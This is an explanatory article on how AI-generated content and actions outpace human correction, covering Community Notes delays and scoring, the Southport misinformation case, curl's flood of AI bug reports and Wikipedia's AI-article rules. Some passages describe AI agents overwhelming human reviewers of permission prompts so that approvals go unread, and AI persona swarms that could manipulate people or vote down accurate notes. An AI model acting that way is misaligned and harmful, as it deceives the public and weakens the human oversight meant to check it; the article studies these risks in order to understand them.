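# The speed gap between AI output and human correction

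## What correction takes, and how delay is measured

The speed gap between AI output and human correction is the difference between how fast AI systems produce content or take actions and how fast people can work together to check and correct the results. A program can generate a convincing false video in minutes, but people usually need hours, and sometimes months, to establish that it is false, agree on what to say and get the correction to viewers. Researchers have studied the human side of this gap mostly on social media, where both the false post and its correction carry a time stamp. The problem is older than generative AI, and much of the evidence concerns false claims that people wrote.

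### A false name in Southport

On 29 July 2024 an attacker killed three girls at a children's dance class in Southport, in north-west England, and police arrested a 17-year-old. According to the BBC's *How a deleted LinkedIn post was weaponised and seen by millions*, a false name for the suspect appeared on X at 16:49, about five hours after the attack. Posts with the name described him as an asylum seeker who had come by boat. Police did not confirm that the name was wrong until midday the next day, about nineteen hours after it appeared. *From rumours to riots* (2024), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that tracks extremism and disinformation, reports that more than 18,000 X accounts had mentioned the name over 30,000 times by 3 p.m. that day. That evening rioters attacked the local mosque and fought the police.

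False or unfounded claims about the attacker had drawn 155 million impressions on X by 9 August, according to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025). That total does not separate views before the police statement from views after it. But *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* (2024) found that tweets typically collect about 80% of their retweets within sixteen hours, so most people who would ever see the earliest posts had probably seen them before the police statement.

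The correction also failed to reach many of the places where the name had spread. ISD found that TikTok was still suggesting the name to people who searched for "Southport" about nine hours after the police statement. In a related LinkedIn post, a local man wrongly wrote that a migrant had carried out the attack. The post reached only a few hundred people before it came down, but screenshots of it got more than three million views on X.

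### The stages of a correction

A deliberative correction is one that several people reach by weighing evidence together. The largest system of this kind is Community Notes, the programme on X in which volunteers write and rate short notes that add context to posts. Fact-checking desks and review boards also work deliberatively. The Southport statement was an official announcement rather than a panel's verdict, but it had to go through much the same steps. Someone has to notice the false post, and someone has to select it from the other candidates, research the claim and draft a correction. Others then judge the draft. Once the platform publishes the correction, it still has to reach the people who saw the original post.

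The process can stall at any of these steps, and an early stall can make the later ones irrelevant. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a Facebook post presented a video as footage of wrecked buildings in Haifa. The post had more than 700,000 views. Several commenters pointed out that the video was AI-generated, six users reported the post to Meta, and Agence France-Presse had identified a very similar TikTok video as AI-generated. The process stalled because nobody selected the post for review. Meta did not review the reports and its partner fact-checkers did not check the post, according to the Oversight Board (2026), the panel that Meta funds to review its moderation decisions. Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025) records that the Board took up the case on 18 November 2025, after a user appealed. By then the war had been over for about five months.

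The delay on Community Notes has two stages, writing a note and judging it. For health-related notes, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours from the post to the first note, and another 7.2 hours until the raters, the contributors who judge whether a proposed note is helpful, reach a verdict. The first figure includes noticing and selecting the post, researching it and writing the note, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of that time was work and how much passed before a willing volunteer saw the post.

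Publishing a correction is the quick part, but it does little for someone who read the post earlier and never returns to it. X notifies users who liked, reposted or replied to a post that later receives a note, but only after the note has been visible for 24 hours, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026). In July 2026 Musk announced that X would also send these users a chat message. Neither measure covers people who only read the post. When ProPublica reviewed debunked posts about the Israel–Hamas war in 2023, notes had typically received a fraction of the views the posts had, though the available counts of note views were well below the true number.

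### Latency

Latency is the time from a post or action to its correction. What a given delay costs depends on how fast the post spreads, and a simple formula connects the two:

share of spread prevented = (share of spread still to come when the correction appears) × (reduction the correction causes)

If a hypothetical post's remaining views halve every six hours, the share of its total views still to come after *t* hours is 2 to the power of −*t*/6. At 15 hours, that share is about 18%. A note that appears then and halves all later views would prevent about 9% of the total.

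| Note appears after | Views still to come | Share of all views prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 79% | 40% |
| 9 hours | 35% | 18% |
| 15 hours | 18% | 9% |
| 28 hours | 4% | 2% |

Timing matters more here than the strength of the correction. If the platform removed the post outright at 15 hours, it would prevent 18% of the views. An ordinary note at two hours would prevent more than twice as many. But a note that only halves later spread can prevent at most half of all views, however early it comes.

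The invented numbers are close to real ones. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, measured a half-life of about six hours for reposts on X and found that notes cut later reposts by 62% on average. However, the halving rule somewhat understates how many reposts a late note can prevent. *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* reports that half of retweets came within about five hours. If retweets had kept halving at that rate, 11% would have remained after sixteen hours, but the actual figure was about 20%.

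Two limits of the formula matter more than that. It describes one post, but the false name in Southport spread across many posts, and the delay starts again with each new copy. It also counts views, which are only a proxy for harm. In April 2025 the X account "Walter Bloomberg" posted a false headline about a pause in US tariffs. Television analysts discussed it, Reuters published a version, and stock markets swung by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18 a.m., according to NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* (2025). A correction two hours later might still have prevented 40% of the views, but it would not have helped anyone who had already traded.

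Published delay figures need care because a few very late notes pull the average up. In the data of Chuai and colleagues, the mean delay was 61.4 hours and the median 18.1. Neither number can go straight into the formula, because the spread of delays also matters. Suppose one note appears at 2 hours and another at 28, on posts with equal reach. Their average delay is 15 hours, but together they prevent about 21% of the views, compared with 9% for two notes that both appear at 15 hours. Publishing some notes very early can therefore prevent many more views, even if others stay slow.

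These delay figures all leave out the notes that never appeared, so a platform could improve its median delay by giving up on difficult posts. In the health data of *Beyond the Crowd*, 87.9% of notes never gathered enough ratings to get a verdict, so the 7.2-hour figure covers only a small minority of notes.

### Throughput

Throughput is the number of items a correction system can decide in a given time. Suppose raters in a notes programme supply 1,000 ratings a day and each verdict requires 10. The programme can then decide 100 notes a day. If volunteers draft 80 notes a day, any delay is due to something other than a shortage of ratings, such as time spent on research or raters not logging in until the evening. If they draft 800, the programme can decide at most one in eight.

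The programme may decide fewer drafts than this maximum. If raters spread their effort evenly over the 800 drafts, each draft gets 1.25 ratings and the programme decides none of them. If they work through the drafts in order of arrival, 4,900 are waiting after a week, and the next one to arrive waits 49 days. A shortage of throughput therefore eventually causes delays, but a system with plenty of capacity can still be slow on every item.

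Faster drafting does not fix a shortage of ratings and can make it worse. The remedies are more raters, fewer ratings per verdict, or a filter that discards weak drafts before they reach raters. In an early example of abundant drafts, the most prolific English-language contributor to Community Notes was a bot-like account that flagged crypto scams, according to findings from the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reported by Fortune (2025). The account submitted more than 43,000 notes between 2021 and March 2025, and 3.1% of them, or about 1,300, went live. Some of the rest may have deserved to fail, but the institute's report suggests that most either went unseen or did not win agreement.

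*Better with Experience* (2026) draws the same distinction for health notes: writing notes faster does not shorten the wait for raters. By a rough calculation using the formula and the two medians from *Beyond the Crowd*, a typical note appears after about 17.6 hours and, under the invented halving rule, prevents some 7% of views. If drafting took no time, the note would appear after 7.2 hours and prevent about 22%. This gain assumes that raters stay as quick as before, which is doubtful if instant drafting also produces ten times as many drafts.

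A correction can also fail for reasons unrelated to either measure. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, posts on X claimed that the candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. The claim came from a one-minute lag in an automated results feed, and county records refuted it. DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, counted 60 proposed notes on 29 such posts, which had about 25 million views between them. Fifty-one of the notes debunked the claim, but X showed none of the 60. The notes had plenty of ratings, but the raters disagreed, and X shows a note only when people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. More raters of the same kind might not have changed the outcome.

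A low rate of correction is hard to interpret by itself because it can have several causes, each with a different remedy. In October 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites, found that 93.1% of the false claims it had identified on X about the US midterm elections carried no Community Note, as reported in The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Some of those posts may never have had a draft note, some drafts may have had too few ratings, and on others the raters may have disagreed.

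### Why deliberate at all

The quickest system would let the first person with an objection attach a label. The Columbia Journalism Review describes how this can go wrong. A draft note under an MSNBC clip of large crowds in Boston wrongly dated the footage to 2017. The clip showed a "No Kings" protest that had just taken place. The judging stage worked, since raters never approved the note and X never showed it to ordinary users. But screenshots of the draft spread anyway, people treated it as a verdict, and Senator Ted Cruz based a now-deleted tweet on it.

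Deliberation is supposed, first of all, to make corrections more accurate, and there is decent evidence that it does. Chuai and colleagues cite experiments in which fairly small crowds made judgments comparable to those of experts. Readers also have to see a correction as legitimate, because one they dismiss prevents little. The same paper cites surveys in which half of US adults, and 70% of Republicans, considered fact-checkers biased. Community Notes seems to do better. In *The trust-consensus paradox*, de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) found broad trust in it across the political spectrum, often even among users whose own posts had received notes. They also suspect that this trust depends partly on how rarely notes appear on divisive subjects, which would make it hard to expand the programme without losing some of it.

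Deliberation also lets people object to a correction or to the lack of one. The Haifa video got a hearing because a user appealed. But people can also use deliberation to attack accurate corrections. De la Fuente and colleagues describe an influencer who urged more than 100,000 followers to vote down a note on posts calling Hurricane Milton a "manufactured weather event". Within an hour the note received a surge of unhelpful ratings, and it then disappeared.

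The safeguards against error and manipulation, such as eligibility rules for contributors and thresholds for agreement, take time to work. Some of the delay in a correction is therefore useful, probably including the hours raters spend comparing a draft with its sources. The hours a false post waits for anyone to look at it add nothing to the correction, so they are the obvious ones to cut first.

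### Actions as well as posts

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands or sending payments. People oversee agents by watching and intervening, or by answering permission prompts, which are requests to approve an agent's next action before it runs.

Latency here is the time until someone stops or undoes a harmful action, and the same formula applies with harm in place of views. If an agent copies private files to the wrong server at a steady rate and needs an hour to finish, a person who stops it after 45 minutes prevents a quarter of the copying. If the agent sends one irreversible payment, only a check before it is sent can prevent the harm.

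The same queue arithmetic applies to permission prompts from AI agents. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each prompt can decide 960 in an eight-hour day. If the agents produce 9,600, nine in ten go unanswered. While an undecided note leaves a false post up, an unanswered prompt leaves the agent idle, which gives the reviewer a strong reason to start approving requests without reading them.

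## How AI changes the amount and pace of material to check

Generative AI can overload a correction system in three ways. People can use it to publish more items, to turn one claim into many versions that each need a check, and to run accounts that post and reply without pause. Researchers have measured the growth in items fairly well but know much less about the other two.

### More items

The best estimate for the web as a whole comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a regularly updated public archive of much of the open web, and ran them through software that detects patterns typical of language models. To correct for the software's errors, they used pages from before 2022 to estimate how often it flags human writing, and labelled test texts to estimate how often it misses AI writing.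 After correction, about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. Since January 2025 that share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year, compared with 4.6 points a year in the two years before.

The exact share is less certain than the trend. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used the same archive as Visokay and colleagues and one of the same detectors, but found signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues put the share for English-only pages at 33%. Bestvater's team counted only pages with significant signs of AI and did not correct for AI text the detector missed, which probably explains much of the gap. Their estimate rises to over a third for pages published since ChatGPT's release. But Pew Research Center, where the team works, reports that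 only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, so this estimate comes from a small and perhaps unusual part of the web.

The share of new articles written mainly by AI seems to have stopped growing. For *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, the marketing firm Graphite ran 55,400 English-language articles through three detectors and found that the share was about half both in early 2025 and a year later. AI text can still become a larger part of the web as a whole, because new pages join an archive that is mostly human-written. Even at a constant share, the number of AI-written articles doubles if people publish twice as many articles overall.

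None of these figures counts false claims, and some AI-assisted text, such as a shop's opening hours polished by a chatbot, adds nothing to a fact-checker's work. A count by NewsGuard (2026) is more relevant. By March it had identified more than 3,000 "AI content farms", sites that publish largely AI-written, often inaccurate news without much human oversight. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the number had doubled within a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. Doubling to 3,000 in a year means an average of about 125 new sites a month, so the later pace suggests an acceleration. Some of the acceleration may reflect better detection, since NewsGuard had just teamed up with a company that makes detectors.

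In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) collected about 150,000 pairs of X posts and Community Notes in which the note called a picture or video misleading. Using keywords in the notes and an AI model that examined the posts, they classified 16.3% of the pictures and 12.8% of the videos as AI-generated. The monthly number of notes on AI-made material rose throughout the data, which run to January 2026, and often jumped after the release of a new image or video generator.

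### Many versions of one claim

With an AI generator, making a new picture for a false claim takes almost as little effort as copying the old one. Software can match an exact copy to an already debunked picture, but it may miss a new version, which someone then has to notice, research and judge. The notes programme in the earlier example could decide 100 notes a day, so a single claim in 50 versions would take up half its daily capacity.

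No one seems to have published a measurement of how many versions a typical false claim now has, so the evidence is limited to individual cases. In June 2026, fact-checkers in seven countries, including Belgium and Brazil, dealt with a wave of AI-generated images of sexualised female football fans at the World Cup, according to a summary by EU DisinfoLab, a group that studies disinformation. The main cause was that platforms pay for popular posts, which gives people a reason to make more variants.

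Written claims are somewhat easier to handle. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, NewsGuard traced 19 false stories to a Russian network of 167 websites that used AI to generate content. Fact-checkers needed to research each story only once, no matter how many of the sites repeated it, but someone still had to find the copies and attach the correction to each.

### Accounts that never log off

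A language model can run an account with an invented name and opinions, and answer anyone who replies, day and night. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of groups of such accounts that work together and imitate how people behave in groups. They think AI could eventually manipulate the beliefs of whole populations. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) apply the warning to Africa.

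AI personas that each write in their own style are much harder to spot than a bot network that repeats one sentence from a thousand accounts. Readers may mistake the personas for independent people who agree. The personas could also repeat a false claim in the replies as fast as anyone refutes it, or sign up as raters and vote down accurate notes.

So far this is mostly a warning about what the technology makes possible, and Schroeder and Cha's team write that the eventual impact is not predetermined. The little data available does not show accounts posting nonstop. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) studied 82,076 misleading posts on X that carried notes rated helpful. Accounts that posted AI-made content averaged 1.44 posts in the data, against 2.43 for other accounts, and had posted less over their lifetime. But the data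 ends in January 2025, and a persona that mainly replies to other people would hardly show up in it.

### Whether AI-made falsehoods spread further

On X, AI-made posts spread somewhat further than others. Drolsbach and colleagues found that the 7.3% of posts in their study that involved AI received on average 40% more impressions and 17% more reposts than the rest. After the researchers adjusted for differences such as topic, use of pictures and account size, the advantage was 12% for impressions and 16% for reposts. Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI-made pictures were 1.56 times as common among the 1% of posts with the most engagement each month as among all noted picture posts. For videos, the ratio was 1.25.

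Much of this popularity seems to come from entertainment. In Drolsbach's data, 19% of the AI-made posts were about entertainment, compared with 10% of the others. A language model, whose labels the researchers checked against human judgments, rated 77% of the AI-made posts as hardly believable, compared with 62% of the rest. Chrysidis and colleagues found that people tended to like AI-made posts rather than repost or discuss them. Both studies depend on volunteers noticing a post and, for the most part, recognising the AI in it, so a fake that fooled everyone would be missing from the data.

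Corrections also start later. AI-made videos waited a median of 11.3 hours for their first note, compared with 9.1 hours for real footage with a false caption. Under the six-hour halving rule used earlier, the extra 2.2 hours reduce the views a note can prevent by about 23%, assuming judging takes equally long for both. Raters then find it easier to agree on the AI-made videos, 36% of which got at least one note with a verdict, compared with 30% of miscaptioned ones. Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that visible flaws in the AI-made videos help raters agree. This may not last, since they also found that automated detectors have become worse at recognising AI images as the generators improve.

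### The case that the fear is overstated

Sceptics accept that AI makes falsehoods cheaper to produce, but doubt that people will believe many more of them. Even before ChatGPT, the web held far more false material than anyone could read, so another million pages would mostly go unread.

The web data fit this argument quite well. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5% of pages on the least-linked sites, but only 11.6% on the most central ones. Graphite reports that AI-written articles mostly don't appear in Google and ChatGPT. Forecasts that AI would dominate the web have also been wrong so far. In 2022, Europol estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). The highest share measured here is Graphite's 50%.

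But links don't reliably show what people see on social media. In Drolsbach's data, AI-made falsehoods came from accounts with fewer followers on average but still got more impressions. People can also encounter a page's claims without visiting it. When NewsGuard tested the 19 stories from the Russian network, some chatbots repeated them as fact.

The sceptics' deeper argument is that people accept and pass on claims that suit what they already think or answer a question they urgently want answered, and even a crude claim is often enough. In Southport, thousands of accounts spread a false name that anyone could have typed. If people who want such claims can already find plenty, a tenfold increase in supply changes little. None of the measurements above tests this, because they record pages and engagement rather than beliefs. AI posts that hardly anyone would believe are popular, which fits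 the sceptics' view, but they would be about as popular if a few convincing fakes caused most of the harm. A proper test would track what people believe as their exposure to AI-made claims rises.

There is better evidence that most viral falsehoods still don't need AI. Chrysidis and colleagues found that 60% of the misleading pictures and 76% of the misleading videos in their data were real material with a false caption. Anyone can still mislead people by reposting old footage with a new date. This was true up to January 2026, but the number of AI-made items was rising, so it may not stay true for long.

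If the sceptics are right about attention, reviewers can safely ignore most false posts, provided they can tell early which ones people will see. *When GenAI Meets Fake News* (Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil, 2025) suggests that this is feasible. It presents a model of how images spread on Reddit, based on signals such as the time to the first repost. Given one viral and one ordinary post, the model ranked the viral one higher about 83% of the time. But some review systems have to deal with every submission, so limited public attention doesn't shorten their queues.

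### Bug reports at curl

curl is free software for transferring data, with perhaps thirty billion installations in phones, cars and other devices. Anyone can report a suspected security flaw, and the maintainers have to assess each report. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, describes the workload in September 2025. Seven people, including Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, handled three or four reports a week, and each assessment took from a few hours to several days.

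At the time, much of the trouble came from AI-written reports describing functions that did not exist and crashes that never happened. According to Stenberg, the share of reports that revealed a real vulnerability fell from above 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025. He asked reporters to declare their use of AI, but they stopped admitting to it after three or four reports, as the Linux news site LWN recounts. Banned reporters could open new accounts. At the end of January 2026, curl closed its bug bounty, which had paid researchers more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

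The flood of reports subsided for a few weeks, then returned in a form that was harder to handle. Fabricated reports have practically disappeared since spring 2026, as Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026), and most reports are now accurate. Maintainers can't dismiss a real flaw just because AI found it, so each report takes longer to process. They also get duplicates because several people often run the same tools and report the same flaw, according to Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026).

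| Period | Reports arriving at curl |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | 3–4 a week |
| May 2026 | more than 1 a day |
| Late October 2026 | about 10 a day for several days |
| 5 November 2026 | 45 in a single email |

The October figure comes from Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* (24 October 2026). Even at two hours each, ten reports a day take twenty hours of work. The November email came from the AI company Anthropic's scanning service, which curl had asked to join. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), the maintainers accepted five of the 45 findings as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the remaining one was so wrong that its proposed fix would have created the flaw it described. Most of the findings were useful, but people had to check all 45 to find the five that mattered most.

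In July 2026, curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for the month. Stenberg describes immediate relief and time for work that the reports had pushed aside, and when the month ended he knew of no harm from the pause. But the pause was still risky. That autumn, one report revealed a flaw serious enough for curl to bring forward its next release. If someone had tried to report it in early July, it could have waited until August.

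Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- or medium-severity flaws in public, so that outsiders can help assess them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg concedes that this gives attackers slightly more time, but sees no way to avoid it. The project also limited each contributor to two open code submissions at a time.

The surge in reports has made curl safer, since its October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, but handling them has taken the maintainers' time and peace of mind. Stenberg, who already worked 50-hour weeks, wrote that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time. More than twenty other projects told him in an informal poll that they were also getting more reports of decent quality (*Daniel's week*, 11 April 2026). Very few reporters help to fix what they find.

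### AI-written articles on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's editors normally discuss an article for a week before deleting it, but someone can write a bad one with AI in minutes. Heise's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* reports that the editor Ilyas Lebleu called the volume of such material an "existential threat" to processes built for long discussion. There seem to be no public counts of such articles. One reviewer of new drafts complained of being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts", according to *Artificial intelligence in Wikimedia projects*.

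In August 2025 the editors agreed that administrators could delete some AI-written articles immediately. The rule covers articles that still contain a chatbot's remarks to its user, such as "Here is your article about…", and articles with invented or plainly irrelevant sources. Speedy deletion removes the week in which another editor might have found proper sources and saved the article, but that loss is probably small because the rule applies only where the author evidently never checked the text. Anyone who removes the chatbot's remarks and cites real sources can avoid speedy deletion, and editors then have to read the article in full.

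The editors later went further with a November 2025 guideline, quoted in Willison (2025), against generating new articles from scratch with language models. In 2026 Wikipedia banned AI-generated articles, though people may still use AI to polish their own text or translate articles from other languages, according to heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. To enforce the ban when an article is well made, editors have to establish whether a person or an AI wrote it, which can be harder than spotting a fake source. If they relied on detectors with the false-alarm rates that Graphite measured, they would wrongly flag 14 to 18 of every 1,000 human-written articles as AI-generated.

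## How Community Notes decides which notes to show

X shows a note only if it has support from people who usually disagree with each other, so a note may never appear even if most of its raters find it helpful. X scores notes for this kind of agreement with a method called a bridging algorithm. The requirement adds to the delay of every note and keeps some accurate ones from ever appearing.

### From proposal to display

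Any user can request a note on a post. If enough people do, X alerts contributors whose earlier notes did well, as *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) describes. New contributors can't write notes until they reach a score of 5 by rating other people's notes. Their score rises when their ratings match the eventual verdict on a note and falls when they don't.

At first, only contributors can see a proposed note. Each rater marks it as helpful (counted as 1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The note starts with the status "Needs More Ratings" and can then become "Currently Rated Helpful", in which case X shows it publicly, or "Currently Rated Not Helpful". The status can change as more ratings arrive, until X locks it after two weeks.

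Most notes never leave the first status, "Needs More Ratings". *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Stanford researchers and X's Community Notes team, reports that of 1.85 million notes up to January 2025, 88.1% had this status, 7.9% were rated helpful and 4.0% not helpful. The status's name is misleading, because it also covers notes that have plenty of ratings but split the raters.

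### The formula

An early version of the programme, which Twitter tested under the name Birdwatch, approved a note if at least 84% of its ratings were helpful. Under that rule, a large enough group with one outlook could get almost any note through. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the bridging algorithm that replaced it. The core of the algorithm is a model that predicts how each rater will rate each note:

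predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The overall average reflects how readily raters call notes helpful, and a rater's leniency is how far that rater departs from it. A rater's viewpoint and a note's slant are positions on a single scale from negative to positive. Their product raises the predicted rating when the rater and note are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides.

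The algorithm works out all these numbers from the ratings alone, by searching for the values that best predict the ratings people gave. Two raters who have judged the same notes alike end up with similar viewpoints. X doesn't ask raters about their politics, but in practice the scale mostly matches political orientation, according to Selvam and colleagues. They explain that a model with more scales might pick up differences in taste, such as a liking for humour, and then reward notes for bridging those differences.

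A note's status depends only on its helpfulness. The product of the rater's viewpoint and the note's slant accounts for the support a note gets because it suits one side, so helpfulness measures the rest of its support.

As an example, suppose that the overall average is 0.2, every rater has a leniency of 0, and half the raters have a viewpoint of −1 and half a viewpoint of +1. If the −1 side rates a note 1 and the +1 side rates it 0, a helpfulness of 0.3 and a slant of −0.5 fit these ratings exactly:

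- −1 side: 0.2 + 0 + 0.3 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1
- +1 side: 0.2 + 0 + 0.3 + (1 × −0.5) = 0

If both sides rate a note 1, a helpfulness of 0.8 and a slant of 0 fit the ratings, since 0.2 + 0 + 0.8 + 0 = 1 for every rater. X normally shows a note if its helpfulness is above 0.40.

| Ratings | Helpfulness | Slant | Above 0.40? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One side 1, other side 0 | 0.3 | −0.5 | No |
| Both sides 1 | 0.8 | 0 | Yes |

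Extra votes from the same side don't help the divisive note. If 90 raters from the −1 side call it helpful and 10 from the +1 side reject it, its 90% approval would have passed the old 84% rule, but the fitted values are still 0.3 and −0.5. A note doesn't need everyone's approval, though. If everyone on one side finds it helpful, it passes in this example once just over a fifth of the other side does too.

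The example leaves out regularisation, a penalty that pulls the fitted numbers towards zero unless the ratings strongly support larger ones. Wojcik and colleagues made the penalty on helpfulness five times as heavy as the one on slant, so the model attributes ratings to viewpoints as far as it can before attributing them to a note's broad appeal. They chose the heavier penalty because they thought it worse to show a bad note than to miss a good one.

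Regularisation affects notes with few ratings most. The following rough estimates use the 2022 penalty and the average of about 69 ratings per note in Selvam and colleagues' data. If the second note in the table received only favourable ratings, half from each side, it would score about 0.29 after six ratings, 0.39 after ten and 0.43 after twelve. The penalty also raises the share of the opposing side that a note has to win, from a fifth to about a third for a note with 69 ratings.

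A note gets the status "Not Helpful" if its helpfulness score is below about −0.05. Since February 2025, it can also get this status if at least three raters on each side have judged it and both sides mostly reject it. The updated version of the same guide (X, 2025) also describes a check on the reasons raters give. If a surprising number of raters mark a note as incorrect, contrary to the model's predictions, X requires a higher score or blocks the note. This check is the closest the published rules come to testing accuracy, but it too relies on raters' opinions.

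### Where the time goes

A note needs at least five ratings before it can receive any verdict, according to *Contributor scores*, a page of X's public guide. Selvam and colleagues add that a note must have at least four helpful ratings, and sometimes more, from each side of the viewpoint scale to be shown. That makes eight the minimum, but a typical note needs about ten because notes with few ratings are penalized.

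Ratings from both sides can be slow to arrive. In the Birdwatch pilot, most people came across notes while using Twitter normally, so an account's followers were much more likely than others to rate notes on its posts. If a false post circulates mainly among people who agree with its politics, its notes may collect ratings from one side for hours. X tries to balance this with a "Needs Your Help" tab and notifications, which X's *Needs Your Help ranking* describes as a way to show each note to people with diverse perspectives.

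A note that passes the threshold may soon fall back below it. Notes that appear and then vanish are confusing, so X runs a second model that predicts which notes will lose their status. Until March 2025, X held those notes back for 30 minutes to gather more ratings. It then began holding all notes for at least 30 minutes and doubtful ones for as much as three hours. Contributors see a preview during the wait. Two weeks later, X allowed the longer wait to end early if the model became confident in the note. It also gave the model more information, such as whether ratings had arrived in a burst and how people had rated other notes on the same post.

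X evidently considers this caution worth a fair amount of delay. It now allows the model to delay up to 60% of the notes that eventually prove stable, compared with 25% before. Under the six-hour halving rule used earlier, a 30-minute wait reduces the views a note can prevent by about 6%, and a three-hour wait reduces them by 29%.

A few months before, in October 2024, X had announced "Lightning Notes", a redesign that sped up the scoring itself. The fastest note in testing went live 14 minutes and 33 seconds after someone wrote it, and 18 minutes and 20 seconds after the post, according to Social Media Today. Until then, notes had generally taken an hour or more. X's *Open-source code* describes a system split into two programs, "prescoring" and "final scoring", each of which X runs as often as possible on the latest data. The split presumably lets X update the scores of new notes without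 first recalculating every rater's viewpoint.

The fastest time was a best case, and no note could have matched it under the 30-minute minimum that X introduced four months later. Faster computing also does not shorten the wait for raters. X has since tested showing previews of notes that get strong early ratings from people with different perspectives. It has also tested a new scoring model, the "Gaussian Model", that it hoped would allow many more notes to be shown.

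### When the sides don't agree

Speed was not the problem in the Los Angeles case described earlier, because the facts were available early. X still showed none of the 60 notes on posts claiming that Spencer Pratt had received no votes in an update of the mayoral count. According to the PolitiFact fact-check *No, Spencer Pratt didn't get zero votes* (McCullough, 2026), the claim arose from a lag at about 8:35 p.m. on election night, 2 June, when an Associated Press feed added new votes for Karen Bass, Nithya Raman and others before it added Pratt's. The complete update gave Pratt 21,870 votes, Bass 12,850 and Raman 9,521.

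Posts with screenshots of the incomplete count were spreading on X by 4 June. The next day Bill Essayli, who led the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, wrote on X that his office had reviewed the county's records and that the claim was false. He was an unusually credible source for sceptics because he worked for the Trump administration and the president had said Essayli's office was investigating alleged fraud in the election. The Los Angeles Times published an explanation the same day, and PolitiFact followed on 8 June.

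On 10 June, DiResta downloaded the notes and used NoteTracker, a dashboard from Toronto Metropolitan University, to separate those with too few ratings from those on which raters disagreed. Raters disagreed on nearly all the notes about Pratt.

Under this formula, writing notes faster would not have helped. In the example above, a note that one side rates 1 and the other rates 0 has a helpfulness of 0.3, whether a volunteer wrote it after five minutes or five days. More ratings don't change that if they split the same way. Such a note can pass only if some people on the opposing side change how they rate it.

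DiResta concludes that a group determined to believe a claim can in effect veto a basic fact-check. The public data doesn't show why individual raters rejected the notes. Some may have disliked the wording or thought a note was unnecessary. But bad wording can hardly explain why all 51 notes debunking the claim failed, since many of them cited the county's results. Beyond this one election, De la Fuente and colleagues found that accurate, well-sourced notes about politically charged events often went unpublished.

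The agreement rule works much better when no political side has a stake in the claim. DiResta's examples include scams, miracle cures, AI-generated images and videos taken out of context. Faster drafts and more raters can help on such posts because raters on both sides are willing to accept a good note.

### Campaigns to vote notes down

People can also organise to remove a note that raters have already approved. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Get Noted* (2025) describes a case from March of that year in which the account Shadow of Ezra claimed on X that Jacqueline Kennedy used "vitamin B" as a code for methamphetamine. X began showing a note refuting this about three hours after a contributor proposed it. The account's owner then asked a Telegram channel's more than 160,000 subscribers to rate the note unhelpful. The note lost its shown status after about a day. Reporters found at least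 twenty similar appeals by this channel and one other.

The timing doesn't prove that the appeal got the note removed. Once X shows a note to everyone, many more contributors see it, and their ratings can lower its score without any campaign. But the influencer's attack on the Hurricane Milton note, described earlier, followed the same pattern and worked within an hour.

In theory, such campaigns could suppress notes on only one side of politics. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulated the algorithm with different numbers of bad raters. Fewer bad raters could break the system when they attacked all helpful notes than when they targeted notes with a particular slant. But a targeted campaign left all other notes untouched, so the programme would have seemed to work normally to anyone who didn't follow the targeted subject. The one visible sign would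 be a drop in the number of published notes with that slant.

In simulations with real rating data, Selvam and colleagues found that a small coordinated group could also push a weak note over the threshold by faking agreement between the sides. X deployed a new defence before the researchers published the result.

The new defence uses ratings that X requests through notifications or the "Needs Your Help" tab. Organisers can't easily choose who receives these requests. If a note scores much worse among these raters than among all raters, X doesn't show it. X also looks for accounts that rate together in suspicious ways, and recalculates a note's score without the most active 0.1% of raters. The original algorithm excluded raters whose early ratings often conflicted with the eventual verdicts. This filter and a similar one for note writers removed roughly half of all raters and ratings in 2022.

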